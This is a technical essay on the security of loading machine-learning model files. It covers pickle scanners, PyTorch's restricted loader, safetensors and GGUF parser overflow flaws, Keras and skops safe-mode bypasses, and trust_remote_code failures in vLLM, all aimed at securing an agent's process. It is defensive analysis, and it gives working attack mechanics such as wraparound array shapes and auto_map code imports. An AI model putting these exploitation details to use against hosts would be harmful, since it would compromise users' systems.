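A scanner that misses 3.2 percent of malicious files would therefore get a perfect result on this benchmark one time in 20, so the test rules out only higher miss rates at 95 percent confidence. Ruling out miss rates above one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 malicious files without a miss.

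Even the 3.2 percent bound assumes that the 92 files are a random sample of those the agent will meet, which they are not. Eighty-three came from the collection that Kellas and colleagues had assembled. Qin and colleagues made the other nine to exploit weaknesses in existing scanners that they had designed DITTO to avoid. Future attackers will choose their files with the scanners in mind, and because DITTO's code is public, they can keep changing a file until it passes. *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) reports that one of its attacks had a 63 percent evasion rate across ten scanners and also got past PyTorch's restricted loader.

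False alarms are a problem because malicious files are rare. Suppose one file in 10,000 is malicious, close to the one in 7,800 that Zhao and colleagues found on Hugging Face. Among 10,000 files, DITTO would catch the malicious one and also flag

9,999 × 0.007 ≈ 70

benign ones. Only about one alarm in 71 would be correct. The benchmark hides this because about one in eleven of its files is malicious. With the same error rates and one malicious file in 10,000, the F1 score would fall from 0.966 to about 0.03. PickleScan would raise nearly 2,900 false alarms for each malicious file, so it is easy to see why users might learn to ignore its warnings.

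A tool that monitors a model while it runs could avoid most of these false alarms. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2026) describes RE-MOAT, which runs the model and records its system calls, or requests to the operating system. It flags any that a model would not normally make while loading, answering or training. In the paper's tests, RE-MOAT had no false alarms or misses across 77,974 models from Hugging Face, 31 demonstration attacks and 334 models from an earlier dataset. If nearly all of the Hugging Face models were benign, the formula above gives a false-alarm rate below about four in 100,000. At the assumed rate of malicious files, that is less than one false alarm for each malicious file.

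However, RE-MOAT looks for attacks on the host computer, so it would have nothing to flag in a pickle that just stores "/" in the agent's settings dictionary. That change writes only to memory the process already owns and needs no unusual system call. A payload that waits for a particular date could also do nothing during the test.

Scanning is still worth doing. If one file in 10,000 is malicious and the scanner misses 3.2 percent of malicious files, the chance that a randomly chosen file is malicious falls to about three in a million once it passes the scan. But a low average error rate does not establish the return-value assumption, which has to hold for every file the loader opens, including one that somebody prepared for this agent.

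A scan could support the proof if it accepted only files whose imports, calls and alterations were all on a list of harmless ones, without trying to judge intent. The engineer would then have to trust that the scanner and the loader read the same stream in the same way, and the seven unusually packaged files show how that can fail. Putting the check inside the loader is simpler because the code that checks a name also decides whether to import it.

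### PyTorch's restricted loader

PyTorch's restricted mode, called weights_only, permits only the functions and classes needed to rebuild a state dict, a dictionary that maps the names of a model's parameters to arrays. According to PyTorch's *Serialization semantics*, the restricted loader cannot import anything while it reads the file. Qin and colleagues list the permitted names in version 2.13, which are mostly number types and classes for storing arrays, plus about a dozen functions for rebuilding them. If the file contains any other name, the loader stops with an error.

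This changes what the engineer has to assume. With the ordinary loader, the frame condition depends on the contents of each file. With a restricted loader, it depends on one piece of code and on a condition that its permitted functions must meet:

for every permitted function f and every list of arguments a, the call f(a) changes nothing outside the object that the loader is building.

A reviewer can check a short list of functions against this condition, and the result applies to every file until the code changes, whereas nobody can review every file that strangers might upload.

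The mode has been the default since PyTorch 2.6, but some libraries, such as flair, switch it off, and others do not require it. CERT/CC, which coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, reports that PyTorch Lightning, a framework for training models, does not enforce the mode when it loads checkpoints. An operator who cannot change such a library can set the environment variable TORCH_FORCE_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD to 1, which imposes the mode on every call to PyTorch's loading function. The variable does not affect code that calls Python's pickle module directly.

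Many older models do not load in this mode. Kellas and colleagues took the 1,500 most popular repositories on Hugging Face that offered only pickle, and traced the files in 1,426 of them. In 219 of those, or 15.4 percent, at least one file used a name that PyTorch does not permit by default. Users downloaded these 219 repositories 79.6 million times in a month. mikaylagawarecki announced the new default in *BC-Breaking Change* and warned that files containing a whole saved model, not just its state dict, would now fail to load.

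When a load fails, PyTorch's error message suggests either switching the restriction off or adding the missing name to the permitted list, in either case only if the user trusts the source. For old files that contain a whole model, PyTorch's documentation recommends switching the restriction off, which means loading the file with the ordinary pickle loader.

Adding a name is a smaller concession, but that name must also meet the condition on permitted functions. For example, permitting getattr so that a YOLO model can load would also let malicious files use it. PyTorch can limit an addition to a single block of code, so that the permission ends once the model has loaded, which is safer than extending the list for the life of the process.

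### PickleBall's policies for each library

Kellas and colleagues built PickleBall, another restricted loader, to accept more models. It derives a separate policy for each library from the library's source code. The analysis starts from the class of model that the library returns. If a class has a `__reduce__` method, PickleBall permits the function that the method returns and examines the types of that function's arguments. Otherwise, it permits the class and examines its subclasses and the types of its attributes. The analysis ends when it finds no new classes.

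The policy lists the names that a file may import and the functions that it may call. For flair, it permits 1,186 names and 62 functions. The flair models that Kellas and colleagues examined used only 34 names and six functions.

Source analysis can also miss something that a benign file uses, such as a record of training settings that someone attached to the model after creating it. PickleBall therefore replaces each unlisted import with a stub, an empty object that raises an error if anything tries to use it. A model that never uses its training settings still works. If the agent uses a stub during the verified loop, the model call fails, which cannot violate the guard's property.

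PickleBall correctly loaded and ran 201 of 252 benign models, or 79.8 percent, compared with 157 for PyTorch's default mode. Its advantage came entirely from the 95 models from flair, the speech library PyAnnote and two generations of YOLO. PyTorch's mode rejected all of them, and PickleBall loaded 46. PickleBall also rejected all 84 files in the malicious set, although Qin and colleagues later concluded that one of these was benign. Loading with PickleBall took 2.62 percent longer on average than with an unrestricted loader written in Python. Kellas and colleagues did not compare it with the faster C version.

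Two of the failures came from MeloTTS, a library that generates speech. PickleBall loaded the models, but the library then opened another pickle during inference, and PickleBall blocked a function in it. A pickle load can therefore happen inside the verified loop, long after startup, so the restriction has to stay active as long as the process runs.

PickleBall guarantees that a file cannot call functions outside its policy, provided that the source analysis has correct information about types. It does not guarantee that the permitted functions are harmless. An attacker might call them in an unexpected order or with unexpected arguments, much as older attacks on compiled programs reuse code already in memory. Kellas and colleagues knew of no such attack on PickleBall but leave open whether one is possible. PickleBall's lists of permitted functions are also longer than PyTorch's default list,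 which makes it harder to review whether the functions are harmless.

### Flaws in the restricted mode

PyTorch's restricted mode has had flaws that could let a file run code. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), an entry in a database of flaws in open-source software, describes a flaw in version 2.5.1 and earlier that let a malicious file run commands even with weights_only switched on. The flaw has a CVSS 4.0 score of 9.3. Ji'an Zhou, who found it, pointed out in OSV's *PyTorch* (2025) that PyTorch's documentation described this mode as safe, so people were using it for protection. Version 2.6 fixed the flaw.

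The second case, CVE-2026-24747, became public in January 2026. MITRE's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (2026) describes a flaw that could let a file corrupt memory and potentially run code. Its CVSS 3.1 score is 8.8. OSV's advisory of the same title attributes the flaw to the restricted loader, which did not properly check opcodes and the metadata describing stored arrays. A list of permitted names does not protect against this flaw, because the flaw is in the code that enforces the list.

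The second flaw affects every version before 2.10, including those from 2.6 onward, where PyTorch made the restricted mode the default. Any proof that relied on the mode in those versions contained a false assumption, whether or not anyone exploited the flaw. An assessment in the CVE record, dated 30 January 2026, lists no known exploitation.

PyTorch's documentation leaves open the possibility of more such flaws, stating that the developers try to prevent memory corruption but that it "might still be possible". It also warns that a file can load without a problem and still contain an object that causes one later. For example, some arrays store only their nonzero entries and the positions of those entries. If the positions are invalid, code that uses the array may write outside the array's memory. In that case, the load itself satisfies the frame condition, but a later model call violates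 it.

The restricted loader therefore belongs in the trusted computing base. An engineer who relies on it trusts a particular version, with restricted mode switched on and a particular list of permitted names. This requires much less trust than relying on every publisher of a pickle file, but the engineer is still assuming, without proof, that a program that reads hostile input works correctly.

### Converting the file on a disposable machine

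Conversion keeps the pickle out of the agent's process. The engineer loads the file once, somewhere it can do no harm, and keeps only the arrays:

1. Copy the pickle to a disposable machine that has no network connection, no passwords and no access to other systems.
2. Load it there, in restricted mode if possible and with the ordinary loader if not. From this point on, assume that an attacker controls the machine.
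3. Extract the state dict and write its names and arrays to a data-only format such as safetensors.
4. Copy out that one file and destroy the machine.
5. On a different machine, compare the names, shapes, number types and values in the new file with those in the original.
6. Remove the pickle from every directory that the agent can read, and configure the agent to refuse pickle files.

The last step is easy to forget, and some loading software may choose the old file if both are present.

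The comparison must run on a different machine, because hostile code on the first one could falsify the result. The checking program must also read the original file without running the pickle. PyTorch's usual file layout makes this practical because the archive stores the raw numbers in separate files, and the pickle mainly describes how to assemble them into named arrays. The program can get the names, shapes and positions from an emulator like DITTO's, then compare the stored numbers with the exported ones. A mismatch would also reveal a pickle whose code altered the weights during loading.

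Shared storage complicates the comparison. When a program saves a small slice of a large array, PyTorch by default writes the whole array. In an example from its documentation, saving a slice of five numbers stores 999 numbers. The checking program must compare only the part that belongs to the slice. Two layers may also share one array. The exporter can then either write the array twice or write it once and leave the agent's code to restore the sharing. Both choices give the same results for a model used only for inference.

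Comparing the values shows that the engineer has the model they intended to use, but it adds nothing to the proof of the guard's property, because havoc already covers altered weights. Names, shapes and number types matter more to the proof, because a numerical kernel that receives an array of the wrong size may read or write outside it. The engineer should check these against what the installed model code expects, not only against the original file, because the publisher chose the shapes in that file too.

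For the same reason, the proof depends little on who converts the file. If the publisher or another user has already uploaded a safetensors copy, the engineer can use it without opening the pickle. A dishonest converter could change the model's answers, but a dishonest publisher could also do this.

Conversion still relies on the disposable machine's isolation while the pickle runs, and the agent still has to trust the code that defines the model's structure. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025), in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, point out that users of weights-only files have to import, download or copy this code separately. If the code comes from an established library that the agent already uses, conversion adds no new author to the trusted computing base. But if it comes from the pickle's publisher, that publisher can still run code in the agent's process.

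Exporting a complete description of the model along with its weights might avoid that problem, but loading that description can also be unsafe. Digregorio and colleagues found six previously unknown flaws that allowed arbitrary code execution in tools that load complete models and advertise security features, including Keras's "safe mode". Some of these tools describe the model in JSON, a plain text data format, so replacing pickle with a data format was not enough. Exporting only arrays gives the loader much less to interpret.

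An attacker who controlled the disposable machine could have chosen every byte of the exported file. The file may have the right extension and still contain a pickle, or a header designed to exploit a bug in the program that reads it. The agent should therefore open it only with a loader that accepts nothing but the data-only format. That loader's parser becomes part of the trusted computing base.

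## Data-only weight formats and the parsers they rely on

A data-only format describes arrays and metadata but has no instruction for importing or calling anything. The most common one is safetensors, which Hugging Face released in 2022 as a safer alternative to pickle. According to Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026), safetensors is now the default format on the company's hub, and the Linux Foundation took over the project in April 2026.

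A safetensors loader still has to read an untrusted header and use its numbers to determine where each array begins and how large it is. If the loader gets that arithmetic wrong, the program may write outside an array and change d, even though the format cannot express commands.

### The layout of a safetensors file

The specification, docs.rs' *Crate safetensors*, divides a file into three parts:

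1. Eight bytes give the length of the header, N, as an unsigned 64-bit integer with the least significant byte first.
2. The next N bytes are the header, written in JSON. For each array it gives a name, a number type, a shape and two offsets, which mark where the array's data begins and ends.
3. The rest of the file holds the raw numbers, one array after another. The offsets count from the start of this part.

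Consider a file with a single array, w, which has two rows and three columns and contains the numbers 0 to 5 as 32-bit floats. Each number takes four bytes, so the data takes 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 bytes. The header is

```
{"w":{"dtype":"F32","shape":[2,3],"data_offsets":[0,24]}}
```

This text has 57 characters. The library that writes the file adds seven spaces to bring the length to 64, a multiple of eight.

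| Bytes in the file | Contents |
|---|---|
| 0 to 7 | The number 64, the length of the header |
| 8 to 71 | The header and seven spaces |
| 72 to 95 | The six floats, row by row |

With rows and columns numbered from zero, the number in row i and column j starts 4 × (3i + j) bytes into the data. The last number, in row 1 and column 2, starts at byte 20 and ends just before byte 24, the array's end offset.

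Hugging Face's developers wrote the reference loader in Rust, a language designed to prevent memory errors. Its source code, docs.rs' *tensor.rs*, makes these checks before it returns any array:

- The file has at least eight bytes, N is at most 100 million, and the header fits inside the file.
- The header is valid JSON with the expected fields and known number types.
- The first array starts at offset 0, and every later array starts exactly where the previous one ends.
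- For each array, the number of elements times the size of an element equals the end offset minus the start offset, and no multiplication overflows.
- The last array ends at the last byte of the file.

The example passes because 2 × 3 × 4 equals 24 − 0 and the three parts add up to the file's length (8 + 64 + 24 = 96).

The rule about consecutive arrays also stops a small file from describing a huge model, which could make a program that copies each array separately run out of memory. One of the library's tests checks that the loader rejects a header in which ten arrays all use the same 16 bytes.

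The specification also requires the header to begin with "{", but the developers have commented out that check in the reference loader. This is probably harmless, because it only lets through headers with leading spaces. Still, a reviewer has to read the loader's code as well as the specification, because the two can differ.

### Array sizes that wrap around to zero

An unsigned 64-bit integer holds values up to 2⁶⁴ − 1. When a product is larger, ordinary machine multiplication keeps only the remainder after division by 2⁶⁴. Suppose a header describes an array of four-byte numbers with the shape 2³² by 2³², and gives 0 as both its start and end offset. The true size in bytes is

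2³² × 2³² × 4 = 2⁶⁶,

or about 74 billion gigabytes. But 2⁶⁶ is a multiple of 2⁶⁴, so the remainder is zero. A loader that multiplies without checking for overflow computes a size of zero, finds that it equals the end offset minus the start offset, and accepts the file.

The program now has an empty array with an enormous shape. If it writes to row 0, column 5, it writes 20 bytes past the start of the array, into memory that belongs to something else. The reference loader avoids this by using multiplication that reports overflow. It has to check the multiplication by the element size as well as the product of the dimensions, because the number of elements can fit in 64 bits even when the number of bytes does not.

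A missed check usually does less damage in Rust than in C or C++. Rust normally tests each array index at run time and stops the program if the index is out of range, while a C++ program may read or write the wrong memory. *Integer Overflow in safetensors-cpp Enables Heap Buffer Overflow via Malicious Model Files*, a researcher's report, describes a separate C++ loader that multiplies dimensions without checking for overflow. The loader accepted a file whose shape implied about 3.7 × 10²⁷ elements, because the product wrapped around to 4. A test program that relied on the shape then wrote past the end of its buffer. The Rust loader rejected the same file.

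The C++ project also has a newer interface written in C. According to *safetensors-cpp (syoyo) heap-buffer-overflow READ in csafetensors_get_tensor_data PoC*, the interface's function for fetching an array's data checks where the data begins, but not where it ends or whether it matches the shape. Both flaws are in the loader, and the Rust library reads the same format safely. An engineer who relies on safetensors therefore has to record which loader and version the agent uses.

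The Rust library contains one unchecked multiplication, in TensorView::new, a function that attaches a shape to data already in memory. *safetensors-poc*, an unconfirmed report from May 2026, rates this as a high-severity flaw and uses the same 2³² by 2³² example. However, the code that loads files does not call this function. It builds each array from header entries that have already passed the checks. The flaw would matter to a program that passed TensorView::new a shape from some other untrusted source.

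### The 2023 audit of safetensors

EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, hired Trail of Bits to audit the safetensors library before it spread further. *Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain et al., 2023) reports the results. Two consultants spent a week in March 2023 reading the Rust code and the Python code that calls it, running analysis tools, and writing tests that generated random files. They found ten problems, three of medium severity and none of high severity.

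Two of the medium-severity problems were missing checks. The loader multiplied dimensions without testing for overflow and did not compare the offsets with the file's length. The third was that few of the library's tests used malformed files.

The safetensors loader ignored extra bytes at the end of a file, so a valid file still loaded after someone appended a second file to it. The auditors built safetensors files that were also valid PDF documents, ZIP archives or Keras models. A scanner might approve such a file as safetensors, and another program might then open it as a Keras model, which can contain code.

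The auditors also found that the JSON standard does not specify how a parser should handle a repeated name. The Rust library rejects a header that contains one, Python's built-in parser keeps the last entry, and a popular Go parser keeps the first. Two loaders could therefore read different arrays from the same file. Havoc covers different weights, but different shapes are a problem for an engineer who checks them with one program and loads the file with another. Using the same library for both steps avoids this problem.

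Hugging Face resolved nine of the ten problems within weeks and added the overflow and length checks to the loader. Some of the other fixes were weaker. The auditors had pointed out that the project's tool for converting PyTorch files ran any code in the pickle, and Hugging Face added a warning and a confirmation message. It left the tenth problem, arrays with no elements, unfixed because PyTorch itself produces such arrays.

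A week's review cannot rule out further flaws, and the code has changed since. For example, the library now supports four-bit and six-bit numbers, so it computes sizes in bits where the audited version used bytes. The auditors' main long-term recommendation was to replace JSON with a binary header, so that developers could generate parsers from a precise description of the format, but the format still uses JSON. A general-purpose library, serde_json, parses the header, and docs.rs' *Safetensors* leaves the exact subset of JSON to that library, so serde_json is also part of the trusted computing base.

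To save time, loaders often map the weight file into memory, so the program reads the weights directly from disk. If another process changes the weights afterwards, only the model's answers change. But a change while the loader is reading the header could undermine the checks, so the file should be stored where no other process can write to it.

### GGUF files and llama.cpp

GGUF is the file format used by llama.cpp, a widely used C and C++ program for running language models locally. Other popular programs, including Ollama and LM Studio, are built on llama.cpp.

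A GGUF file begins with a binary header that gives the number of arrays and the number of metadata entries. Each metadata entry has a name, a type and a value, which may be a number, a string or a list. The entries hold the model's settings, its tokenizer's vocabulary and often a chat template. The header then gives each array's name, dimensions, number type and offset. The raw numbers follow, starting at a multiple of an alignment value that the file can set.

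A loader has more to check in a GGUF file than in a safetensors header, because the file supplies string and array lengths, type codes and the alignment value. Many GGUF files also store compressed weights in blocks, so the loader has to divide by the number of elements in a block when it calculates sizes.

The llama.cpp developers have had to fix the same kind of overflow more than once. OSV's *CVE-2025-53630* (2025) describes an integer overflow in the function that opens a GGUF file, which could make it read or write outside its memory. In March 2026, *CVE-2026-27940* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, reported that the fix had missed parts of the same file. The loader could still reserve too little memory and then write at least 528 bytes of the attacker's data past the end. Build b8146 fixes the second flaw.

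Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-33298* (2026) describes a real case of the wraparound in the 2³² by 2³² example. For certain dimensions, llama.cpp computed an array's size as 4 megabytes when the true size was in the exabytes, or billions of gigabytes. A later step could write past the end of the buffer, which might let an attacker run their own code. Build b7824 contains the fix.

The vocabulary can also cause memory errors. According to OSV's *CVE-2025-49847*, llama.cpp converted the length of a token (a piece of text in the vocabulary) to a smaller integer type before checking it, so a very large length could pass the check. The program then copied the token at its original length. Build b5662 fixed this.

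Some parser flaws do not threaten the guard's property directly. Debian's *CVE-2026-52131* describes a file that makes the GGUF reader fail an assertion, which normally only stops the program. Ollama's GGUF loader had a flaw, CVE-2026-7482, that let a stranger on the network read memory past the end of an array. trackr.live's *Bleeding Llama* reports that this could expose other users' prompts and the server's passwords, and that version 0.17.1 fixes it. Reading memory does not change d, but a stolen password might give the attacker another way to write files.

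A build of llama.cpp from b8146 onwards should include the fixes for all four memory-corruption flaws described above, but six other problems in the GGUF parsers have been public since 15 May, when *Security Advisory* (2026) listed them on the oss-security mailing list without CVE numbers or a fixed version. The one it rates as critical is that the loader sets no upper limit on the alignment value, which can cause an overflow on 32-bit systems. Another is that the Python reader accepts any number of dimensions, while the C++ loader allows at most four. Engineers use the Python reader to inspect and convert files, so a file may reach it before it reaches llama.cpp.

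In *Breaking Local AI Runtimes*, Tokarev and Itach (2026) report ten further flaws in llama.cpp. Five were still unpatched when they checked build b9445 on 1 June, and they published their own patches. The unpatched flaws include two in the server and one in the code that restores a saved conversation state. An agent that saves and restores such states therefore has another file parser in its trusted computing base.

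Even a program that reads a pickle without running it can have a memory-safety flaw. The image generator stable-diffusion.cpp has its own C++ parser for PyTorch checkpoints, and OSV's *CVE-2026-47750* (2026) describes a buffer overflow in the parser's code for reading the GLOBAL opcode. The program that compares a converted file with the original pickle also has to read the pickle, so it too should run on a machine separate from the agent's.

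### Formats that describe the whole model

For a safetensors file, an installed library defines the model's computation. A GGUF file names one of the model architectures built into llama.cpp. Other formats describe the computation as well as the weights, and the loader has to interpret that description.

| Format | Description of the computation | What the loading or running software does with it |
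|---|---|---|
| Keras | JSON text that names layers and their settings | Finds Python classes and functions by name and calls them |
| skops, for scikit-learn models | JSON text that describes a tree of Python objects | Rebuilds the objects after comparing their types with a list |
| TensorFlow SavedModel | A graph of TensorFlow operations | Runs the operations, some of which can access files |
| ONNX | A graph of operations from a predefined set | Runs those operations, plus any from add-on libraries |

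The safety of a model description depends on how much it can express. XGBoost, a library for decision-tree models, also saves its models as JSON, but they all have the same basic structure, so the library supplies the computation and the file only fills in values. The JSON in a Keras or skops file, however, can name a Python function and its arguments, so the file can do much the same as the GLOBAL and REDUCE opcodes in a pickle.

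Keras has a "safe mode", on by default, that blocks layers containing saved Python code. The skops developers promote their format as secure, and its loader requires the user to approve any type that is not already trusted. Digregorio and colleagues found six flaws, three in Keras and three in skops.

| Product | Flaw | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| Keras | A file could name an ordinary Python function as a layer, and Keras would call it | Version 3.9 limits imports to trusted modules |
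| Keras | A file could use Keras's own functions to switch safe mode off | Keras accepts fewer kinds of object and blocks several internal functions |
| Keras | Safe mode had no effect on files in the older HDF5 format, and Keras gave no warning | Version 3.11.3 applies safe mode to these files |
| skops | The loader checked an object's type but not which of its parts the file asked for | Version 0.12.0 checks both |
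| skops | The loader checked one function name and called another | Version 0.12.0 requires the two to match |
| skops | The tool that writes a model's description page used a pickle loader for any file that was not a ZIP archive | Version 0.13.0 requires the user's permission |

The second Keras flaw got around the fix for the first. That fix limited imports mainly to Keras's own modules, but an attacker could still use a function inside Keras that turned off safe mode.

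When Digregorio and colleagues reported the third flaw, Google's security team declined to treat it as a vulnerability and said it no longer regarded safe mode as a security boundary. In its words, "Loading untrusted models is like running untrusted code". The Keras developers fixed the flaw anyway. Many users may not have the fixes, since Keras 2 releases from 2023 still had more downloads than most versions of Keras 3.

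Scanners did not reliably catch these attacks. With Hugging Face's permission, the researchers uploaded their demonstration files several weeks after the flaws became public. The hub labelled two of the three skops files "Safe" because none of its scanners supported the format.

The researchers also surveyed a small sample of 53 people who had loaded or shared models, recruited through social media and personal contacts. Participants rated, from 1 to 10, how comfortable they would be running short scripts that loaded a shared model. With Keras's safe mode off, the average was 4.5, and 44 people worried that the file might run code. Turning it on raised the average to 7.8 and reduced the number worried to eight. PyTorch's restricted mode raised the average less, from 5.9 to 7.0. Participants were more comfortable with safe mode than with PyTorch's restricted mode, although safe mode has to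 secure a much more expressive format. The name "safe mode" may have reassured them. They may also have seen a risk in having to get a PyTorch model's code separately.

### File access through TensorFlow's own operations

A TensorFlow SavedModel can break the frame condition even if the loader has no flaws. It stores a graph whose nodes are operations, such as multiplying two arrays, and whose links carry results from one operation to the next. TensorFlow answers a request by running the operations in order.

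Most of these operations only compute, but some TensorFlow operations read a file into the graph or write a result to a file, for legitimate purposes such as loading images or vocabularies. As Digregorio and colleagues note, Zhu and colleagues have shown that attackers can misuse TensorFlow's functions to access files and the network during inference.

Suppose the agent uses a SavedModel whose graph includes an operation that writes to a file outside /srv/agent/out:

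1. The loader reads the graph and the weights correctly. No code runs, and d keeps its value.
2. The agent calls the model, and TensorFlow runs the graph, including the operation that writes the file.
3. The model returns an ordinary path and text, and the guard checks the path as usual.

The forbidden write happens in the second step, before the guard checks anything. The call has changed the file system as well as r, so "havoc r" no longer describes it. TensorFlow did what the graph specified, so there is no bug to patch. A graph can also contain conditions, so it might write the file only for certain inputs and behave normally in every test.

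To treat a graph format as data, an engineer would have to show that

for every permitted operation o and all inputs a, running o on a changes nothing except o's output.

The operations run on each model call must meet the same condition as the functions that a restricted pickle loader permits. TensorFlow's full set of operations fails this condition, and its developers warn that loading an untrusted SavedModel is unsafe. ONNX comes closer to meeting it because its standard operations are limited and mostly mathematical, but add-on libraries can extend the set. An engineer could read the graph before loading it and reject any operation that is not on a reviewed list. Kellas and colleagues knew of no real attacks through either format as of 2025, but a proof must also cover attacks that nobody has tried.

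### What the parser has to guarantee

As with a restricted pickle loader, the frame condition for safetensors depends on one program and not on the author of each file. The parser has to meet this condition:

for every sequence of bytes b, parse(b) either fails or returns arrays that lie inside b and match their shapes, and it changes nothing else.

The evidence for the reference loader consists of tests and the 2023 audit, not a proof. Some tests generate random valid files and confirm that the arrays survive being saved and loaded again. Others give the loader malformed files, such as those with overflowing shapes, missing bytes or extra data at the end, and confirm that it rejects them. These tests cover only some values of b.

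A proof for every b looks feasible. The source file that contains the checks has fewer than 900 lines before its tests, and many of those are for writing files. The JSON library is harder to verify, but a team could do it, or replace the library with a small parser that accepts only the few kinds of entry a header needs. The binary header that Dahlgren and colleagues recommended would make the task easier still.

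With a data-only weight format, the engineer assumes that the file is not a program instead of assuming that its author is honest. The engineer must then trust a parser, but one small enough to test thoroughly and perhaps to verify.

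## Code, tokenizers and chat templates shipped with the weights

Loading a model repository can run code even if all its weights are in safetensors. Besides weights, a repository usually contains configuration files, a tokenizer and a chat template, and it may contain Python files that define the model's structure. *A Rusty Link in the AI Supply Chain* (Ding, Fu and colleagues, 2025) points out that attackers can use configuration files to run unauthorized code, and that researchers have studied these files much less than the models themselves.

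### How a configuration file names code to import

Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading and running models, has built-in code for many model architectures. Researchers with a new design can publish their model before the library supports it by adding their own Python files to the repository. An entry called auto_map in the configuration file, config.json, then links each kind of object that Transformers needs to a class in one of those files:

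```
{
  "model_type": "example",
  "auto_map": {
    "AutoConfig": "configuration_example.ExampleConfig",
    "AutoModelForCausalLM": "modeling_example.ExampleModel"
  }
}
```

The text before the dot is the name of a Python file, and the text after it is the name of a class. If a program loads this repository with custom code enabled, Transformers takes these steps:

1. It downloads config.json and parses it. This changes nothing else, because the file is plain JSON.
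2. It looks up "AutoConfig" in auto_map, downloads configuration_example.py and imports it. Python runs everything at the top level of a file when it imports it.
3. It creates an ExampleConfig object, which runs more of the publisher's code.
4. It does the same with modeling_example.py and ExampleModel.
5. It opens the weight file and copies the arrays into the new model.

The publisher's code runs twice before Transformers opens the weights, so the choice of weight format does not affect whether it runs. An auto_map entry has much the same effect as the GLOBAL and REDUCE opcodes in a pickle, but is more convenient for an attacker because the code comes in the same download. In the proof, loading a repository with such an entry is a havoc of everything the process can write.

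The trust_remote_code setting is supposed to prevent Transformers from running a publisher's code without the user's permission. When it is false, Transformers should use only its built-in classes and stop with an error if the model needs any others. When it is true, the library imports the publisher's files with all the rights of the process. The setting doesn't inspect or confine the code. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, analyzed 612 online discussions and found that many users thought the setting only allowed the library to load metadata, while others confused it with choosing a model version.

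tokenizer_config.json may have its own auto_map entry, so an agent that loads only the tokenizer locally and runs the model on another machine may still import a publisher's Python files into the process that holds d.

### Four advisories about one server

Setting trust_remote_code to false protects a user only if the loading software enforces the setting. Several versions of vLLM, a widely used open-source inference server, failed to enforce it. The table also includes a related flaw in which vLLM stopped performing a different check on the configuration file.

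| Flaw | What went wrong | Affected versions |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-22807 | vLLM imported the files named in auto_map without consulting the setting | 0.10.1 up to, but not including, 0.14.0 |
| CVE-2026-27893 and CVE-2026-4944 | Two of vLLM's model files always set trust_remote_code to true | 0.10.1 up to, but not including, 0.18.0 |
| CVE-2026-41523 | Python's optimized mode removed a check on a function name | All before 0.22.0 |

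NVD's *CVE-2026-22807* (2026), an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, describes a vLLM server that ran code from a model repository during startup. OSV's *GHSA-2pc9-4j83-qjmr* (2026) explains that, to decide which class to use for a model, vLLM passed every auto_map entry to the Transformers function that imports the file, without checking trust_remote_code. Because the code ran before the server accepted any requests, an attacker who could influence the repository or local directory from which the server loaded its model did not need access to its network interface.

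A similar flaw, CVE-2025-66448, had already appeared in vLLM's code for reading configurations. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2015* (2026), that attack used two repositories, and the victim only had to load the first. An auto_map entry can name a file in a different repository, so someone who examined every file in the first would have found no Python code.

The fixes for these flaws did not cover every path. Some models consist of several parts, such as an image encoder and a language model, and vLLM loads each part separately. For two model families, NemotronVL and KimiK25, the developers had hardcoded trust_remote_code=True in the calls that load a part. Users who had upgraded to version 0.14.0 for the earlier fix and explicitly turned custom code off could still end up running a stranger's Python files. Version 0.18.0 corrected this, according to the NVD entry for CVE-2026-27893.

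CVE-2026-4944 is almost certainly a duplicate of CVE-2026-27893. GCVE's *GHSA-7972-PG2X-XR59* (2026), a copy of the vLLM developers' advisory for CVE-2026-27893, and NVD's *CVE-2026-4944* (2026) describe the same fault in the same two files, nemotron_vl.py and kimi_k25.py. GitHub supplied the earlier record in March, and huntr.dev, a site that collects reports of security flaws, supplied the later one in May. The later record mentions only version 0.14.1, so an engineer running version 0.16 who read that record alone might wrongly conclude that the flaw did not affect them.

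Red Hat, which sells products containing vLLM, advises customers in *CVE-2026-4944* to load only trusted models until they can install the fix. This is sensible, but people turn off custom code precisely because they do not fully trust a model's publisher.

CVE-2026-41523 exploits a different part of config.json from auto_map. The file can name an activation function, a mathematical function used inside the model, which vLLM then finds by name and calls. An assert statement checked the name first. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-50140 · Pypi · Vllm* (2026) reproduces the advisory, which describes the assert as the only control on what the file could load. But Python has an optimized mode that skips all assert statements. On a server running in that mode, the check didn't run, and publishing a malicious model was enough to run code there, according to NVD. The flaw's CVSS 3.1 score is 7.5,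 lower than the 8.8 for CVE-2026-22807, because the attack works only in optimized mode.

In this case, both the source code and the server's settings would have looked correct to a reviewer. The assert was in the right place and tested the right condition, but a command-line option passed to Python removed it.

### What a setting can establish

A configuration setting has no effect except through the code that reads it. An engineer who writes "trust_remote_code is false" among the assumptions of a proof is really assuming something about the loader:

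whenever the loader imports a file or calls a function that a repository names, it first checks that the operator has permitted this.

The vLLM flaws are counterexamples to that claim. To confirm it, someone would have to find every place in vLLM and Transformers where a name from a file can lead to an import or a call, and repeat the search after each upgrade. The developers missed some of these places while fixing others.

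It is more reliable to leave no untrusted code for the loader to import, so that even a loader that ignores trust_remote_code has none to run. Before deployment, the engineer can delete the Python files from the model's directory and remove every auto_map entry from its configuration, including entries nested in the settings for individual parts of the model. Setting the environment variable HF_HUB_OFFLINE to 1 stops Hugging Face's libraries from fetching files from another repository. These steps would have blocked the auto_map attacks on vLLM, but not the attack through the name of an activation function. To block that attack, the engineer also has to review the remaining settings or write a new config.json that contains only the numbers and names the installed model code needs.

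If a model works only with its publisher's code, someone can read the Python files, copy them into the project's own source code and load them as an ordinary library. The publisher's code is then part of the trusted computing base, but the publisher can no longer change that copy with a new upload.

These flaws threaten d directly only if vLLM runs in the agent's process, which is possible because vLLM is also a Python library.

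### Custom code on public hubs

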